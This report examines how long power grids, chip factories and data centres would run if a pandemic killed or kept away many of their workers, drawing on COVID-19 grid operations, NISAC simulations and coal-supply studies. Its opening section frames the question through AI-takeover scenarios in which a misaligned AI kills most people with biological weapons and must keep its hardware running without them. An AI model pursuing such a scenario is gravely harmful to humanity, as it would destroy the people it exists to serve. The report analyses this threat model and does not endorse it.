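# How Long Power Grids, Chip Factories and Data Centres Would Run After Mass Human Deaths

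## What do grids, chip factories and data centres need people for?

Large-scale computing depends on data centres to house the computers, electricity grids to power them, and chip factories to make new processors to replace the ones that fail. All three need people to keep them running. A pandemic that killed or disabled a large share of those people would leave the machines intact. How long would the machines keep working, and how many workers could each kind of plant lose before it stopped?

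Electricity companies already plan for a mild version of this. The extreme version comes from the debate about AI risk. In some accounts of AI catastrophe, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, outlives a pandemic that kills most or all of humanity. To do so, it needs its hardware to keep running. In one ending of AI 2027, a detailed forecasting scenario, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, but by then there is a robot economy, whose factories were already making a million new robots a month at the end of 2028. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, also puts the robots before the pandemic. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that without such robots, an AI that killed everybody would be killing itself. One commenter objected that the group had overlooked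 partial fixes an AI might find, but agreed that the AI would need living humans for "more than zero days". How long it would need them depends largely on staffing and engineering.

### The people behind one computation

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the answer comes from a model running on GPUs, the type of processor used to train and run most large AI models. The GPUs sit in a data centre, a building full of servers, with cooling equipment to remove their heat and electrical equipment to take in power and bridge short interruptions. In a normal week, technicians there replace failed parts, reseat cables, service pumps and switchgear, and respond to alarms.

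Microsoft's first Fairwater facility, a very large data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, had nearly 550 full-time employees on site in June 2026, and the company expects around 800 once a second building is fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). The 550 probably includes contractors, since Microsoft (2025) had projected about 500 employees and contractors together, and Wisconsin Public Radio reported in May 2026 that the company had hired around 375 people for full-time roles, with another 125 to come. Construction took nearly 10,000 workers over two years, so running such a data centre takes far fewer people than building another.

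The power comes from a grid of power stations, long-distance transmission lines, and local lines that reach each customer. Supply has to match demand at every moment. When it doesn't, the grid frequency (the rate at which the alternating current cycles, 60 times a second in North America) starts to drift. Operators in control rooms keep supply and demand in balance. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes this work at PJM, which manages power for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States. Its operators tell power producers to raise or lower output, watch for overloaded lines, and work out how much generation the next day will need. They also train for eight weeks of every year.

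Few people do this work. *Human Resources Operations Report* (Herms, 2026) lists 1,030 employees and 49 contractors in February 2026 at ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. Of the employees, 155 worked in system operations and 103 in system planning and weather. ERCOT doesn't own power stations or lines, so the count excludes the people who maintain them.

That second group is far larger. Power-station staff run the boilers, turbines and reactors and maintain them between runs, and line crews repair what breaks outdoors. Miners, pipeline workers and train crews supply the fuel, which can travel a long way. The Powder River Basin in Wyoming alone produced about 40 per cent of American coal in 2018, and trains carried some of it as far as Georgia (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*).

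GPUs are made in fabs, factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines do most of the routine handling, but engineers and technicians work day and night to adjust machine settings, trace defects and repair equipment. Other plants, often in other countries, cut up the finished wafers, enclose and wire the chips (packaging), and test them. Equipment suppliers build the fabs' machines and provide the service engineers and spare parts that keep them usable.

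In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee speaks of thousands of people in Taiwan who each know some very specific thing, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid one fault. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate for the chip industry as a whole rather than for one fab, and Lee says he doesn't know the business well enough to hold a strong view. Much of what these people know is tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has written down.

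It is hard to say where the supply chain ends. Cotra traces it back to the mining of quartz for silicon. Lee adds people who are easy to miss when tracing the chain from the chip, such as the worker who climbs a pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or whoever has to be present at one particular mine in Chile. Clara Collier, who chaired their debate, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy. She is right over periods of years, but the separation works well enough for short periods because a running data centre doesn't need quartz mined that week.

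### How soon each absence would tell

Neglecting some of this work would cause trouble within minutes, while other tasks could go undone for a year before anyone noticed. The table sorts the main tasks by how soon trouble would begin if nobody did them. The boundaries are rough estimates, and a system may keep running after trouble begins.

| Absence felt after | Grid | Data centre | Chip supply |
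|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds (already automatic) | Generators correcting frequency, switches isolating faults | Batteries and software covering a failure | Control of each machine during a process step |
| Hours to days | Control rooms, next-day schedules | Cooling and power alarms | Stopped machines, drifting settings |
| Weeks | Fuel deliveries, line repairs | Failed parts, fuel for back-up generators | Gases, chemicals, routine servicing |
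| Months to years | Overhauls, nuclear refuelling, large spare parts | Replacement GPUs | Spare parts and new machines from suppliers |

Automatic equipment does the fastest jobs, which nobody could do by hand. When a big power station drops out, the grid's frequency starts falling at once. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, gives six seconds for stopping the fall. After a loss of 2,750 megawatts, roughly two large nuclear reactors, the frequency has to stop falling at or above 59.3 hertz. People start to matter in the next stage, when the standards allow 15 minutes to bring supply and demand back into balance. The "hours to days" figure for a control room therefore depends on luck. On a quiet afternoon an empty control room might make no difference until evening, but after a major failure it could matter within 15 minutes.

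PJM keeps a second control room running in parallel at all times. This protects against the loss of a building but much less against a shortage of operators, because the second room also needs qualified people.

In the weeks tier, how long a facility runs depends on the stock on site. A coal plant can burn the coal in its yard after the trains stop, but Wormuth and colleagues describe American coal stockpiles as thin and the supply chain as surprisingly fragile. They add that pandemic planners usually focus on the transmission system and pay little attention to fuel.

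Tasks that can wait a long time are easy to underrate because emergency plans deliberately postpone them. In 2020 American utilities sent home engineers and managers they classed as non-essential. These staff were responsible for maintaining, testing and designing substations and protection systems, and Wormuth and colleagues call them essential in the long term. A utility can sensibly stop overhauls for two months to protect its control room, but over two years this would run down the equipment that the control room manages. Replacing GPUs can wait especially long. AI Impacts puts their working life at about five to seven years, so if every fab closed tomorrow, most data centres would be unaffected for some time.

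### Absent workers and dead ones

Pandemic plans deal mainly with absenteeism. This is the share of workers who are away from work at a given time for any reason, such as illness, caring for relatives, fear or quarantine. Most absent workers come back. Permanent workforce loss refers to workers who have died or can never return to work.

Ontario's planners treat staff absences and deaths differently. IESO's *Ontario Pandemic Influenza Plan for Continuity of Electricity Operations* (2020), written by the province's grid operator with companies in the industry, tells those companies to prepare for 20, 30 or 40 per cent of staff to be away in the worst week of a wave, and half that share for the rest of the wave. These are planning assumptions; the health authorities had declined to give a rate. Under the plan's assumptions, fewer than 1 per cent of the general population would die, so it calls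 for no extra preparation for deaths. Its top severity category covers any disease that kills at least 2 per cent of those who catch it, including one that kills half.

If the Ontario assumptions held in Texas, a severe wave would keep 62 of ERCOT's 155 system-operations employees away in the worst week and 31 in the weeks after, and then nearly all of them would return. If 40 per cent of the department died, 62 people would also be absent in the first week, but most of their posts might still be empty a year later. Herms reports that ERCOT took 91 days on average to fill a post in early 2026 and filled four posts in five from outside the organisation. That was in an ordinary labour market with 5,730 applicants, and new recruits still have to train. The wider industry has few workers to spare. Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026) describes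 a labour shortage even without a pandemic, and puts the robot fleets that might relieve it a few years off.

The effect of staff losses depends on which people are lost as well as how many. A power station that has lost 30 per cent of its staff may keep running if the losses fall evenly on jobs that many people can do, but it may not if they include the only two people who can do an essential job. Wormuth and colleagues point to nuclear refuelling, which involves hundreds of steps and highly specialised crews, and to utility engineers whose certifications make them hard to replace.

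The risk of losing a skill entirely rises steeply as more staff die. If a plant depends on 100 separate skills, each held by five people, and a fraction *p* of the staff die at random, the chance of losing all five holders of a given skill is *p*⁵, and the chance of losing at least one skill completely is 1 − (1 − *p*⁵)¹⁰⁰. That chance is about 3 per cent if a fifth of the staff die and 96 per cent if half die. The numbers are invented, and real deaths would not be random. People who share a skill often share a room and would infect each other, which raises the risk. However, survivors can sometimes relearn a lost skill from manuals and by trial and error, and not every lost skill stops the plant.

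### Why a pandemic is not like a storm

Utilities have long experience with disasters, but mostly with ones like hurricanes, which damage equipment and leave most workers alive. Many utility employees have a second role at the company during storms, and utilities in places the storm missed send crews under mutual assistance agreements.

In a pandemic, the main danger is that the people running critical operations are missing. Disease does not bring down power lines or burn out transformers, as Wormuth and colleagues observe, so the grid enters the crisis in working order. It also has less demand to meet. IESO expected demand to fall by as much as 10 per cent in a severe pandemic as factories and offices closed. For the first days or weeks, the grid is therefore in a much better position than after a hurricane.

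Utilities would struggle to get outside help in a widespread pandemic. They recruit senior engineers almost entirely from other utilities, which doesn't help when all of them are short-staffed at once. Under IESO's guide, owners of transmission lines consider whether mutual assistance and suppliers could still support essential work. IESO allows for a gap of a few days to a few months between a global alert and a local outbreak, although the 2009 influenza spread from Mexico to Ontario within days. If outbreaks were staggered, utilities could lend each other some crews, but a utility expecting its own outbreak within a month would have good reason to keep its crews at home.

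The shortage of workers would affect many industries as well as many regions. During the 1918 influenza, illness disrupted the coal supply, and anthracite shipments to New York City reportedly fell about 17 per cent below normal. Storms would still cause damage during a pandemic, and the remaining workers would have to make repairs that normally depend on borrowed crews.

Many utilities wrote or revised pandemic plans after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The 2009 influenza was too mild to test those plans, so their first real test came in 2020.

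## How did power grids cope with staff shortages in COVID-19?

Power grids got through the pandemic without widespread blackouts. Early in 2020 this was far from certain, and network operators were telling customers to keep a torch handy. In *Resilience of electric utilities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Skarvelis-Kazakos, Van Harte and colleagues report no extensive blackouts, but they couldn't tell whether the operators' precautions explained this or utilities had reported fewer outages.

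In its spring 2020 assessment, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, had so far found no specific threat to reliability (Vasquez, 2020, *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst*). But it warned that utilities might lose too many staff to safely supply the customers they had committed to serve. American power companies were asking how they would run for nine months with 40 per cent fewer workers and no outside help. Ontario's planners had also planned for a 40 per cent shortage, but only for the worst week of a wave.

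### Living at the control room

Grid operators worried most about their control rooms, where a few specialists work close together and are hard to replace. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) compares what grid operators did in the eastern United States, Australia, Europe, India and Brazil. All of them restricted access to the control room. Some lengthened shifts from 8 hours to 12, which meant fewer handovers, and many split their control-room staff into teams that never met.

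Spare control rooms made it easier to keep the teams apart. PJM already had two control rooms and turned its training simulator into a third, and it could run the whole system from any one of them. Western Australia's operator upgraded its backup room to a full second control room, then had the day and night crews work in different places. Indian control centres set up small backup rooms on other floors of the same building. Some operators instead kept their backup room empty so that staff would have an uncontaminated room to move to after an outbreak (Skarvelis-Kazakos et al.).

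The strictest measure was sequestration, or housing key workers on site, apart from their families, to protect them from infection. New York's grid operator, NYISO, was among the first to try it. According to its report *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 31 operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers volunteered. After testing negative, they moved into trailers at the two control centres on 23 March 2020 and stayed for eight weeks. Staff at one site worked nights and staff at the other worked days. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* adds that seven of the team were on duty at a time, in 12-hour shifts. Fourteen people a day could therefore run the control room for the whole state, and the 31 operators were enough for slightly more than two such crews.

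Some operators waited for a trigger before sequestering staff. The New York Power Authority, a state-owned power company, began sequestering transmission operators on 27 December 2020 because of the percentage of essential staff who were in quarantine, ill or on other COVID-related leave (*NYPA Statement*, 2020). The statement doesn't give the percentage. Absence rates among skilled craft workers or infection rates in the surrounding county could also have triggered the move.

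| Operator | Who lived on site | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYISO, New York State | 37 people, including 31 operators | Eight weeks from 23 March 2020 | NYISO |
| PJM, eastern United States | A group of dispatchers | 11 weeks in 2020, then December 2020 to March 2021 | Chen and colleagues |
| National Grid, north-eastern United States | 200 workers, then a second 200 | From March 2020, with a changeover at the end of the month | Wormuth and colleagues |
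| ELES, Slovenia | Six operators | Two weeks, then a relief team from home quarantine | Wormuth and colleagues |
| New York Power Authority | Operators at one transmission control centre | "A number of weeks" from 27 December 2020 | New York Power Authority |

It is hard to say how much sequestration helped, because the Australian, Indian and Brazilian operators kept their control rooms working without it. Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues say that utilities separated and confined their staff without hard evidence that these measures worked. Chen and colleagues concede that, looking back, one might think operators "went overboard", but they defend the caution as part of the job. Their defence seems fair, since nobody knew in March 2020 how deadly the disease would be to people of working age.

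Sequestration also meant that one infected person could pass the disease to a whole crew living together, so operators had to test everyone before they moved in and keep testing them afterwards. Many American utilities couldn't get enough tests in April 2020, and Vasquez reports that some were hesitating to sequester anyone.

Some control rooms also brought back operators who had moved to other departments. NERC and the federal energy regulator recommended recalling capable retired operators too, even those whose certification had expired. Jim Slevin, president of the Utility Workers Union of America, objected that retirees were the most vulnerable to the virus, and that someone unfamiliar with recent changes to the equipment could be badly hurt or killed. By late April there were no reports of any utility recalling a retiree. If a utility couldn't otherwise meet its minimum staffing (the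 smallest qualified crew with which it can run safely or legally), industry guidelines included the more extreme option of having operators who had tested positive keep working, isolated together in one room.

### How many workers were away

No government seems to have published an absence rate for electricity workers alone, so the measured figures cover wider groups. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* (Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues, 2020) used a monthly household survey to measure absence among full-time workers in the United States. It counted workers as absent if illness, injury or quarantine had cut their week's work below 35 hours. In April 2020, 2.2 per cent of full-time workers were absent, about the normal rate for the season.

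The absence rate among installation, maintenance and repair workers, who include car mechanics as well as power-line crews, was 3.5 per cent in March and 2.0 per cent in April. Among production workers, who include meat packers as well as power-station operators, it reached 3.7 per cent in April, which was significantly above normal but less than a tenth of the 40 per cent in the plans. The comparison is rough, because the survey left out people who stayed at home from fear or to look after children, and a national average may not show a bad outbreak at one plant.

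Australia had a harder time in January 2022, when the Omicron variant spread after the country had kept infections fairly low. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Insights into hours worked, January 2022* (2022), 449,900 people, or 3.4 per cent of everyone employed, were off sick for an entire week, more than four times the usual number for January. Including people who worked fewer hours because they were sick, the total was 744,000, or about 5.6 per cent. Total hours worked fell by 8.8 per cent from December, partly because of summer holidays.

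About 3.2 million employed Australians did no work because they were on holiday leave, seven times the number off sick all week. Employers can cope with absence on that scale when they know about it in advance and can choose who goes when. A much smaller number of people calling in sick can be harder to cover, particularly if they all work on the same crew.

Illness was only one of the reasons staff missed work during the pandemic. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business Conditions and Sentiments* (2022), 22 per cent of employers, and 65 per cent of large ones, said that COVID-19 was keeping some staff from work. Of the affected employers, 82 per cent cited isolation or quarantine rules, 73 per cent illness, 41 per cent caring duties and 21 per cent fear of infection. These are percentages of businesses, so they can't be used to work out how many workers each one was missing.

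Governments could ease staff shortages by relaxing quarantine rules. RNZ (2022) reported on 13 January that Australia was extending an isolation exemption to energy workers. The head of the Treasury had warned that day of absenteeism of up to 10 per cent. The exemption took effect in Victoria on 18 January. The Premier of Victoria's *A Safe And Sensible Return To Work For Essential Workers* (2022) limited it to cases where the employer could not keep operating without the worker and had exhausted its other options. A rule change like this can bring healthy people back to work overnight, so a good part of COVID-19 absenteeism was reversible, unlike deaths.

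The effects on Australian electricity companies look modest. Jemena, a network company, told customers that illness and isolation had reduced its field crews (*COVID-19 impacts on services including gas and electricity connections*, 2022). It was putting critical maintenance first, and customers might wait longer for other services, including gas connections. The national grid operator met power companies in Victoria and Queensland the same month to discuss labour, parts and planned maintenance (AEMO, 2022).

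There are even fewer figures for deaths. In spring 2020, the Daily Herald's *Get ready for more, longer blackouts* reported a union official's count of at least 10 deaths among American utility workers. The count was early and probably incomplete, and it doesn't show how many caught the disease at work. The utilities' own planners also lacked data. *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19* (White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues, 2020), co-written by staff of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, describes a lack of good figures on how long people took to recover after hospital, how many stayed away because a relative was ill, and how much mental health delayed a return to work.

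### Repairs without borrowed crews

No recorded blackout seems to have started because a control room or power station ran out of staff. One American power station shut down briefly after an infection. A control-room operator worked the end of a shift with a cough, returned 10 days later still coughing, and tested positive after the manager sent the operator home. Two colleagues without symptoms isolated for 14 days, and the plant stopped while cleaners disinfected the control unit. Vasquez, who describes the case, mentions no customers losing power. When one power station stops, others on the grid can usually make up the difference.

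Storm repairs were more exposed because utilities rely on mutual assistance agreements to send each other repair crews, and these came under strain almost at once. Storms had cut power to more than 1.3 million American customers by the morning of 13 April 2020, but the usual mass movement of crews didn't follow. Stay-at-home orders got in the way, as did the crews' practice of sharing truck cabs, trailers and hotel rooms. An industry council advised companies not to send crews into areas with significant outbreaks. Utilities feared that visiting workers would bring the virus with them, or catch it and take it home.

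Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told plant managers to plan as though no outside help would come. He still expected utilities to help each other on a smaller scale. The Daily Herald article predicted longer blackouts as a result, but gives no repair times to show whether they happened.

The clearest case of a staff shortage affecting customers' electricity supply comes from India. Cyclone Amphan struck on 19 and 20 May 2020, during the national lockdown, and caused blackouts. Skarvelis-Kazakos and colleagues say a shortage of workers hampered the repairs, although quick deployment cut the restoration time significantly. The shortage probably left some customers without power for longer, but the researchers don't estimate how many extra hours.

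India's lockdown also kept workers from inspecting transmission lines, and faults from vegetation and poor clearance rose significantly. Most of the missing inspectors were presumably healthy but unable to travel, though trees grow into uninspected lines whatever the reason for the inspectors' absence.

### The overhauls that waited

Overhauls in PJM's region usually happen in spring, when demand is low and power stations can stop for repairs. In 2020, PJM worked with the owners of power stations and lines to reschedule the overhauls. European operators postponed some planned overhauls and cancelled others, and Indian operators scheduled fewer transmission outages during the lockdown.

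Operators had some room to do this. NERC (2020) judged in June that each North American region it assessed had enough generating capacity for the summer peak, whether or not the pandemic lowered demand. In South Africa, operators even did more maintenance, because lower demand meant the grid could spare more generators.

PJM's backlog seems to have been manageable. Chen and colleagues report that power-station owners postponed work until later in the year or split long overhauls into shorter ones, and had completed a significant amount of it by the end of 2020. Australia avoided a serious problem by letting specialist maintenance workers cross closed borders.

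In France, delayed maintenance still threatened the electricity supply about 21 months after the first lockdowns. The National (2021) reported on 31 December that the pandemic had disrupted maintenance at the nuclear reactors that supply most of the country's electricity. RTE, the French grid operator, warned that cold weather in January could force it to reduce voltage or cut power for up to two hours. It is unclear how much of the delay came from absent workers, because distancing rules and travel limits also slow reactor maintenance.

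### The trouble with low demand

Lockdowns closed offices, factories and railways, and electricity demand fell. Homes used more, but not enough to offset the fall. Demand in Ontario dropped by about 10 per cent, as its planners had expected for a severe pandemic. Wormuth and colleagues found that demand in the second week of April 2020 was 25 per cent lower in Spain, 17.7 per cent lower in Italy and 14.2 per cent lower in the United Kingdom than in a similar week in 2019. Sweden, which had the lightest restrictions of the countries they compared, used 2.1 per cent more. India's demand fell by 25 to 30 per cent.

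Lower demand leaves more spare capacity if a power station fails, but it also makes voltage harder to control. A long transmission line raises the voltage because it behaves partly like a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Heavy current roughly cancels this rise, but when demand is low the voltage can climb high enough to damage equipment. Large power stations can hold it down, but fewer of them are running at those times.

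Operators in the United States, Europe, Australia and Brazil all had to deal with high voltage in 2020. They switched on voltage-lowering coils called reactors, switched off capacitors, and in some places disconnected whole lines. In India, the number of high-voltage lines that operators kept switched off for this reason tripled. The Indian grid also had fewer large generators spinning to resist sudden changes in frequency, so losing one gigawatt of supply would have moved the frequency by about 0.13 hertz, compared with about 0.1 hertz before the lockdown.

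Low demand can create a lot of work for grid operators, as it did in Italy in April 2020. Large industrial users took 34 per cent less electricity than a year earlier and railways took 60 per cent less, while solar panels and wind turbines kept producing whatever the weather allowed. On Sunday 5 April, renewable sources supplied an average of 70 per cent of demand. At times that month, southern Italy had about two gigawatts more generation than it could use.

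Terna, which runs the Italian transmission system, kept some gas and coal plants running because it needed them to control voltage and to cover sudden losses. To make room for them, it cut imports and used surplus power to pump water uphill into reservoirs, releasing it through turbines in the evening. It also intervened far more often after the daily electricity market had closed. The volume of output it ordered producers to cut was 113 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 125 per cent higher in April. It turned off little wind and solar generation, and only as a last resort.

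All this work needed skilled people. Forecasters also had to adjust their models without data from earlier lockdowns. On 16 March, PJM cut its demand forecast from roughly 100,000 megawatts to 94,500, and actual demand was about 95,500. A deadlier pandemic would probably lower demand further and leave fewer people to rebalance the system.

### Why COVID-19 was an easy test

COVID-19 killed many people but spared most of those of working age. Groenewold and colleagues suggest that absence from work stayed near normal in spring 2020 partly because the people most likely to fall ill were over 70. Utilities lost some workers permanently, but there is no sign that any grid lost a large share of its operators or everyone with an essential skill. The pandemic therefore provides evidence mostly about absenteeism, and little about permanent workforce loss.

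Absences were also short, and they didn't all come at once. Slovenia could replace its six operators after two weeks because a healthy second team was waiting at home. PJM ended its first sequestration, then began another months later when infections rose in Pennsylvania. A utility can keep rotating crews as long as enough people stay well or recover in time for their turn.

Supplies also mostly kept coming. Manufacturers of grid equipment slowed down worldwide, and utilities in PJM's region had few spares, but Chen and colleagues report no major effects on transmission or distribution in Australia, Italy or Brazil. Even the sequestered crews depended on people outside. The New York operators got their tests at a hospital in Albany and lived on frozen pot pies and macaroni cheese for a few days until their caterers could get fresh food. That food might never have arrived in a pandemic that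 killed a large share of the people outside.

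## How many absent workers can a grid tolerate?

COVID-19 never kept enough electricity workers at home to show where a grid would fail. For heavier losses there are only models and planning documents, several of them written before 2010 amid worry about bird flu. The fullest is *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations* (2007), by the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center (NISAC). NISAC does modelling for the US Department of Homeland Security and has staff at the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories. It concluded that even an influenza pandemic like that of 1918 would be unlikely to disrupt the power grid. In 2008, two public-health researchers studying the same threat were much more worried, mainly because they considered absences among coal miners and train crews rather than power-station operators.

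### A pandemic made mostly of fear

NISAC first simulated the spread of a strain resembling the 1918 influenza. One simulation tracked individuals through their daily movements in six counties of southern California, and another tracked infection across the whole country. NISAC ran seven scenarios with different public responses, then calculated how many workers would be missing in each county and industry.

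In the scenario with no countermeasures, more than a quarter of the population fell ill, but absence in the energy industry peaked at 6 per cent because people fell ill at different times and most recovered. Fear-40, the scenario with the highest absence, used the same disease but had up to 40 per cent of people choosing to stay at home for about two weeks around the peak. Absence in the energy industry then reached 28.6 per cent. The comparison suggests that nearly four-fifths of the missing energy workers in Fear-40 were at home out of fear or caution.

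Between 1.2 and 1.5 million Americans died in the simulation, at most about half a per cent of the population. Fear-40 therefore tests the effects of severe absenteeism with very little permanent loss of workers.

Some places also fared much worse than the national average. Infrastructure across most of the country lost more than 30 per cent of its workers at the peak, and some hospitals, water plants and power stations in Alabama lost more than 40 per cent.

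### From missing workers to idle power stations

NISAC used two models of the grid. One simulated the American power system as a whole, tracking how its parts affected each other over time. The other was a physical model of the transmission network, divided into its management regions. For both, NISAC assumed that large coal plants would stop once more than 35 per cent of their workers were absent, and nuclear plants once more than 50 per cent were.

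NISAC then looked for plants of more than 500 megawatts in or near counties where absence was above 25 per cent, and found 59 that might run short of staff. For each generating unit at these plants, it compared the number of workers likely to turn up with the minimum needed to keep it running. It found that 21 units, with a combined capacity of 8,797 megawatts, were at risk of standing idle. It assumed that they would all stop at once, when winter demand was highest. This was pessimistic, since demand is that high for fewer than 500 hours a winter.

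| Region | Units at risk | Capacity at risk (megawatts) | NISAC's judgement of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest (MISO) | 8 | 2,474 | Adequate unless there are abnormal outages |
| Central plains (SPP) | 3 | 2,074 | Adequate |
| Mid-Atlantic and nearby states (PJM) | 6 | 1,739 | Adequate |
| South-east (Southern) | 2 | 1,046 | Adequate |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 1 | 762 | Adequate |
| Carolinas | 1 | 703 | Inadequate without reliable imports |

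The Carolinas had only 1 per cent spare capacity at peak demand, so the loss of a single unit left them dependent on power from neighbouring regions. They could import up to 2,700 megawatts, which would be ample if those regions had that much to sell. NISAC acknowledged that its estimates became less certain if those regions cut their exports, which they might well do if they were short of staff too.

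The result also relied on overtime. NISAC assumed that utilities would move to 12-hour shifts in an emergency, which reduced the estimated number of idle units by about 35 per cent, because two 12-hour shifts cover a day with a third fewer people than three 8-hour shifts. But NISAC thought extended hours reasonable for only two or three weeks, so a longer shortage would idle some of those units.

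### Where the cut-offs came from

The 35 and 50 per cent cut-offs were assumptions. NISAC cited no plant where anyone had measured them, and said it would need to consult the utilities concerned to be more confident in its results.

A different cut-off could reverse the finding. NISAC also tried the extreme assumption that a plant would stop if a single operator were absent, and found that utilities would have to ration power, area by area, to prevent large blackouts. Real plants are not that fragile, but NISAC doesn't say how many absences they would have to tolerate for the grid to cope. It reports only that the grid copes if coal plants can lose a third of their staff and can't meet demand if they can't lose anyone.

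There is some reason to doubt the nuclear figure in particular. In a survey that NISAC used elsewhere in the study, a government advisory council classed 49 per cent of workers in the nuclear sector as critical. A nuclear plant with half its staff absent would still have all its critical workers only if everyone absent were non-critical. But influenza would keep critical workers away too, and if absences were random, about half of them would be missing.

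The plant data also had flaws. NISAC's list of the nuclear plants with the heaviest staff losses includes Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which had closed permanently in 1992.

NISAC itself found that the risk of failure depended less on the average loss of workers than on how automated each facility was, how old it was, and how many of its staff could do each other's jobs. This is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

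### The legal minimum at a reactor

Nuclear plants have one staffing threshold that is set by law rather than estimated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant with a single reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on site for every shift while the reactor is running. Because this minimum is a fixed number of people, the percentage of staff a plant can lose depends on how many licensed operators it started with.

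Suppose a plant has 30 licensed operators, an invented figure, and runs two 12-hour shifts a day. Each shift needs four of them, so the plant has to fill 56 individual shifts a week. If each person works four shifts a week, 14 people are enough, and the plant can lose just over half of its licensed operators. If each person works six, 10 are enough and the plant can lose two-thirds, though it probably couldn't keep up that schedule for long. At least half of those left would have to be senior operators.

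NISAC's figure of 50 per cent is not absurd by this calculation, but the calculation covers only the control-room crew. A reactor also needs guards, firefighters, maintenance workers and other staff.

Nuclear plants can't easily borrow operators from one another. NISAC identified the Farley plant in Alabama, where absence approached 50 per cent at the peak, as the only nuclear plant that might have to shut down. Its owner had two other nuclear plants and could in principle have sent staff from them, but those operators would have needed certification for Farley or an exception from the regulator. The regulator can grant an exception quickly, but the operators would still need to learn how the plant works.

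### What the planners prepared for

NERC avoided naming a failure threshold. NERC's *Responding to a Pandemic Outbreak* (2009), advice to the industry during the swine flu pandemic, instead describes three tiers of absence:

| Tier | Absence in the worst week | Absence in the rest of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Up to 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Moderate | Up to 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
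| Severe | Up to 40 per cent "or greater" | 20 per cent |

Ontario's planners used the same figures. A utility was to combine its absence tier with the fatality rate of the disease to look up its level of response, which ranged from routine monitoring to "full activation", in which it would do only essential work. Either severe absence or a disease in the deadliest category was enough to require full activation.

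The tiers are triggers for action, and a utility in the severe tier should still be supplying power. NERC asked companies to report if absence was nearing a level that could affect essential operations, but it didn't suggest what that level was. It also warned them against acting too soon, because emergency measures use up resources they might need later.

NERC and the US Department of Energy's *High-Impact, Low-Frequency Risk to the North American Bulk Power System* (2010) came out of a two-day workshop in November 2009. According to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC and DOE Release Bulk Power System Risk Report* (2010), the workshop concentrated on events that are rare or have never happened but could be disastrous for the grid: pandemics, coordinated attacks and electromagnetic disturbances such as solar storms.

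### Counting the miners

A fully staffed power station still stops when it runs out of fuel. In *Pandemic Influenza, Electricity, and the Coal Supply Chain*, Kelley and Osterholm (2008) argued that planners had looked after the power companies' own staff but neglected the people who supplied them with coal, which generated 48.6 per cent of American electricity in 2007. They thought a pandemic would probably break the supply chain somewhere. They considered a collapse of the whole grid possible in theory, but expected regional disruptions, with coal running short by the end of the first wave.

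Much of that coal came from the Powder River Basin, where 6,399 miners at 17 mines dug 479.5 million short tons in 2007, or about 75,000 tons each. Some drove 400-ton trucks that few others could handle safely. If a driver who made ten trips a shift missed ten shifts, 40,000 tons would go unmoved, enough to fill three trains.

The coal trains also needed specialists. Coal bound for Georgia travelled 1,400 miles, and a single train might need 12 dispatchers and 11 successive two-person crews, each of which had memorised its own stretch of track.

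Kelley and Osterholm used the events of 2005 as evidence of what a disruption would do. That year, damage to the railway severely reduced coal shipments from the Powder River Basin. They chose this example because missing miners and train crews would have a similar effect on deliveries. The comparison is useful but imperfect. The 2005 disruption hit a single route while the rest of the economy was healthy, so repair crews and alternative suppliers were available. A pandemic would not damage the track, but it would remove workers everywhere.

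Most modern boilers are built for one type of coal, so switching to another is hard. During one shortage, a large power station near Atlanta nearly stopped running and had to import suitable coal from Indonesia, even though there were mines nearby.

They also used the 1918 influenza as a precedent, searching the archives of the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Daily Tribune* for reports of coal shortages. The fall in anthracite shipments to New York, mentioned earlier, shows that influenza could disrupt coal supplies. But the mines of 1918 relied far more on manual labour than modern mines do, and newspaper reports are a poor guide to total output. This history makes the danger believable but doesn't show how many absent workers a modern mine could tolerate.

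Kelley and Osterholm were least convincing on numbers. They wrote that losing even 5 per cent of the miners would severely reduce output, but they had no model to support this. The truck example works only if nobody covers the absent driver's shifts. They also assumed that demand for coal wouldn't fall, although they cited an industry projection that electricity use would drop by 1 to 9 per cent.

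### Why the two studies disagree

Kelley and Osterholm could have found better numbers in NISAC's own railway model. In that model, 14 per cent absence reduced the capacity of 18 of the country's largest sorting yards by only about 10 per cent, but the yards were already so busy that wagons would arrive faster than the crews could handle them. The queue would grow until the staff came back, and could then take six months or more to clear. At 28 per cent absence, demand on the yards would be 60 to 70 per cent above their capacity if customers shipped as much as usual. NISAC expected them to ship much less, but still forecast enormous disruption for two months or longer.

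In its work on electricity, NISAC considered whether gas might run short but didn't apply its railway result to coal deliveries. Coal usually travels in whole trains that don't need sorting, which makes the omission less important, but those trains still share tracks, crews and locomotives with other rail traffic. NISAC did say that railways might have to give priority to food, fuel and medical supplies.

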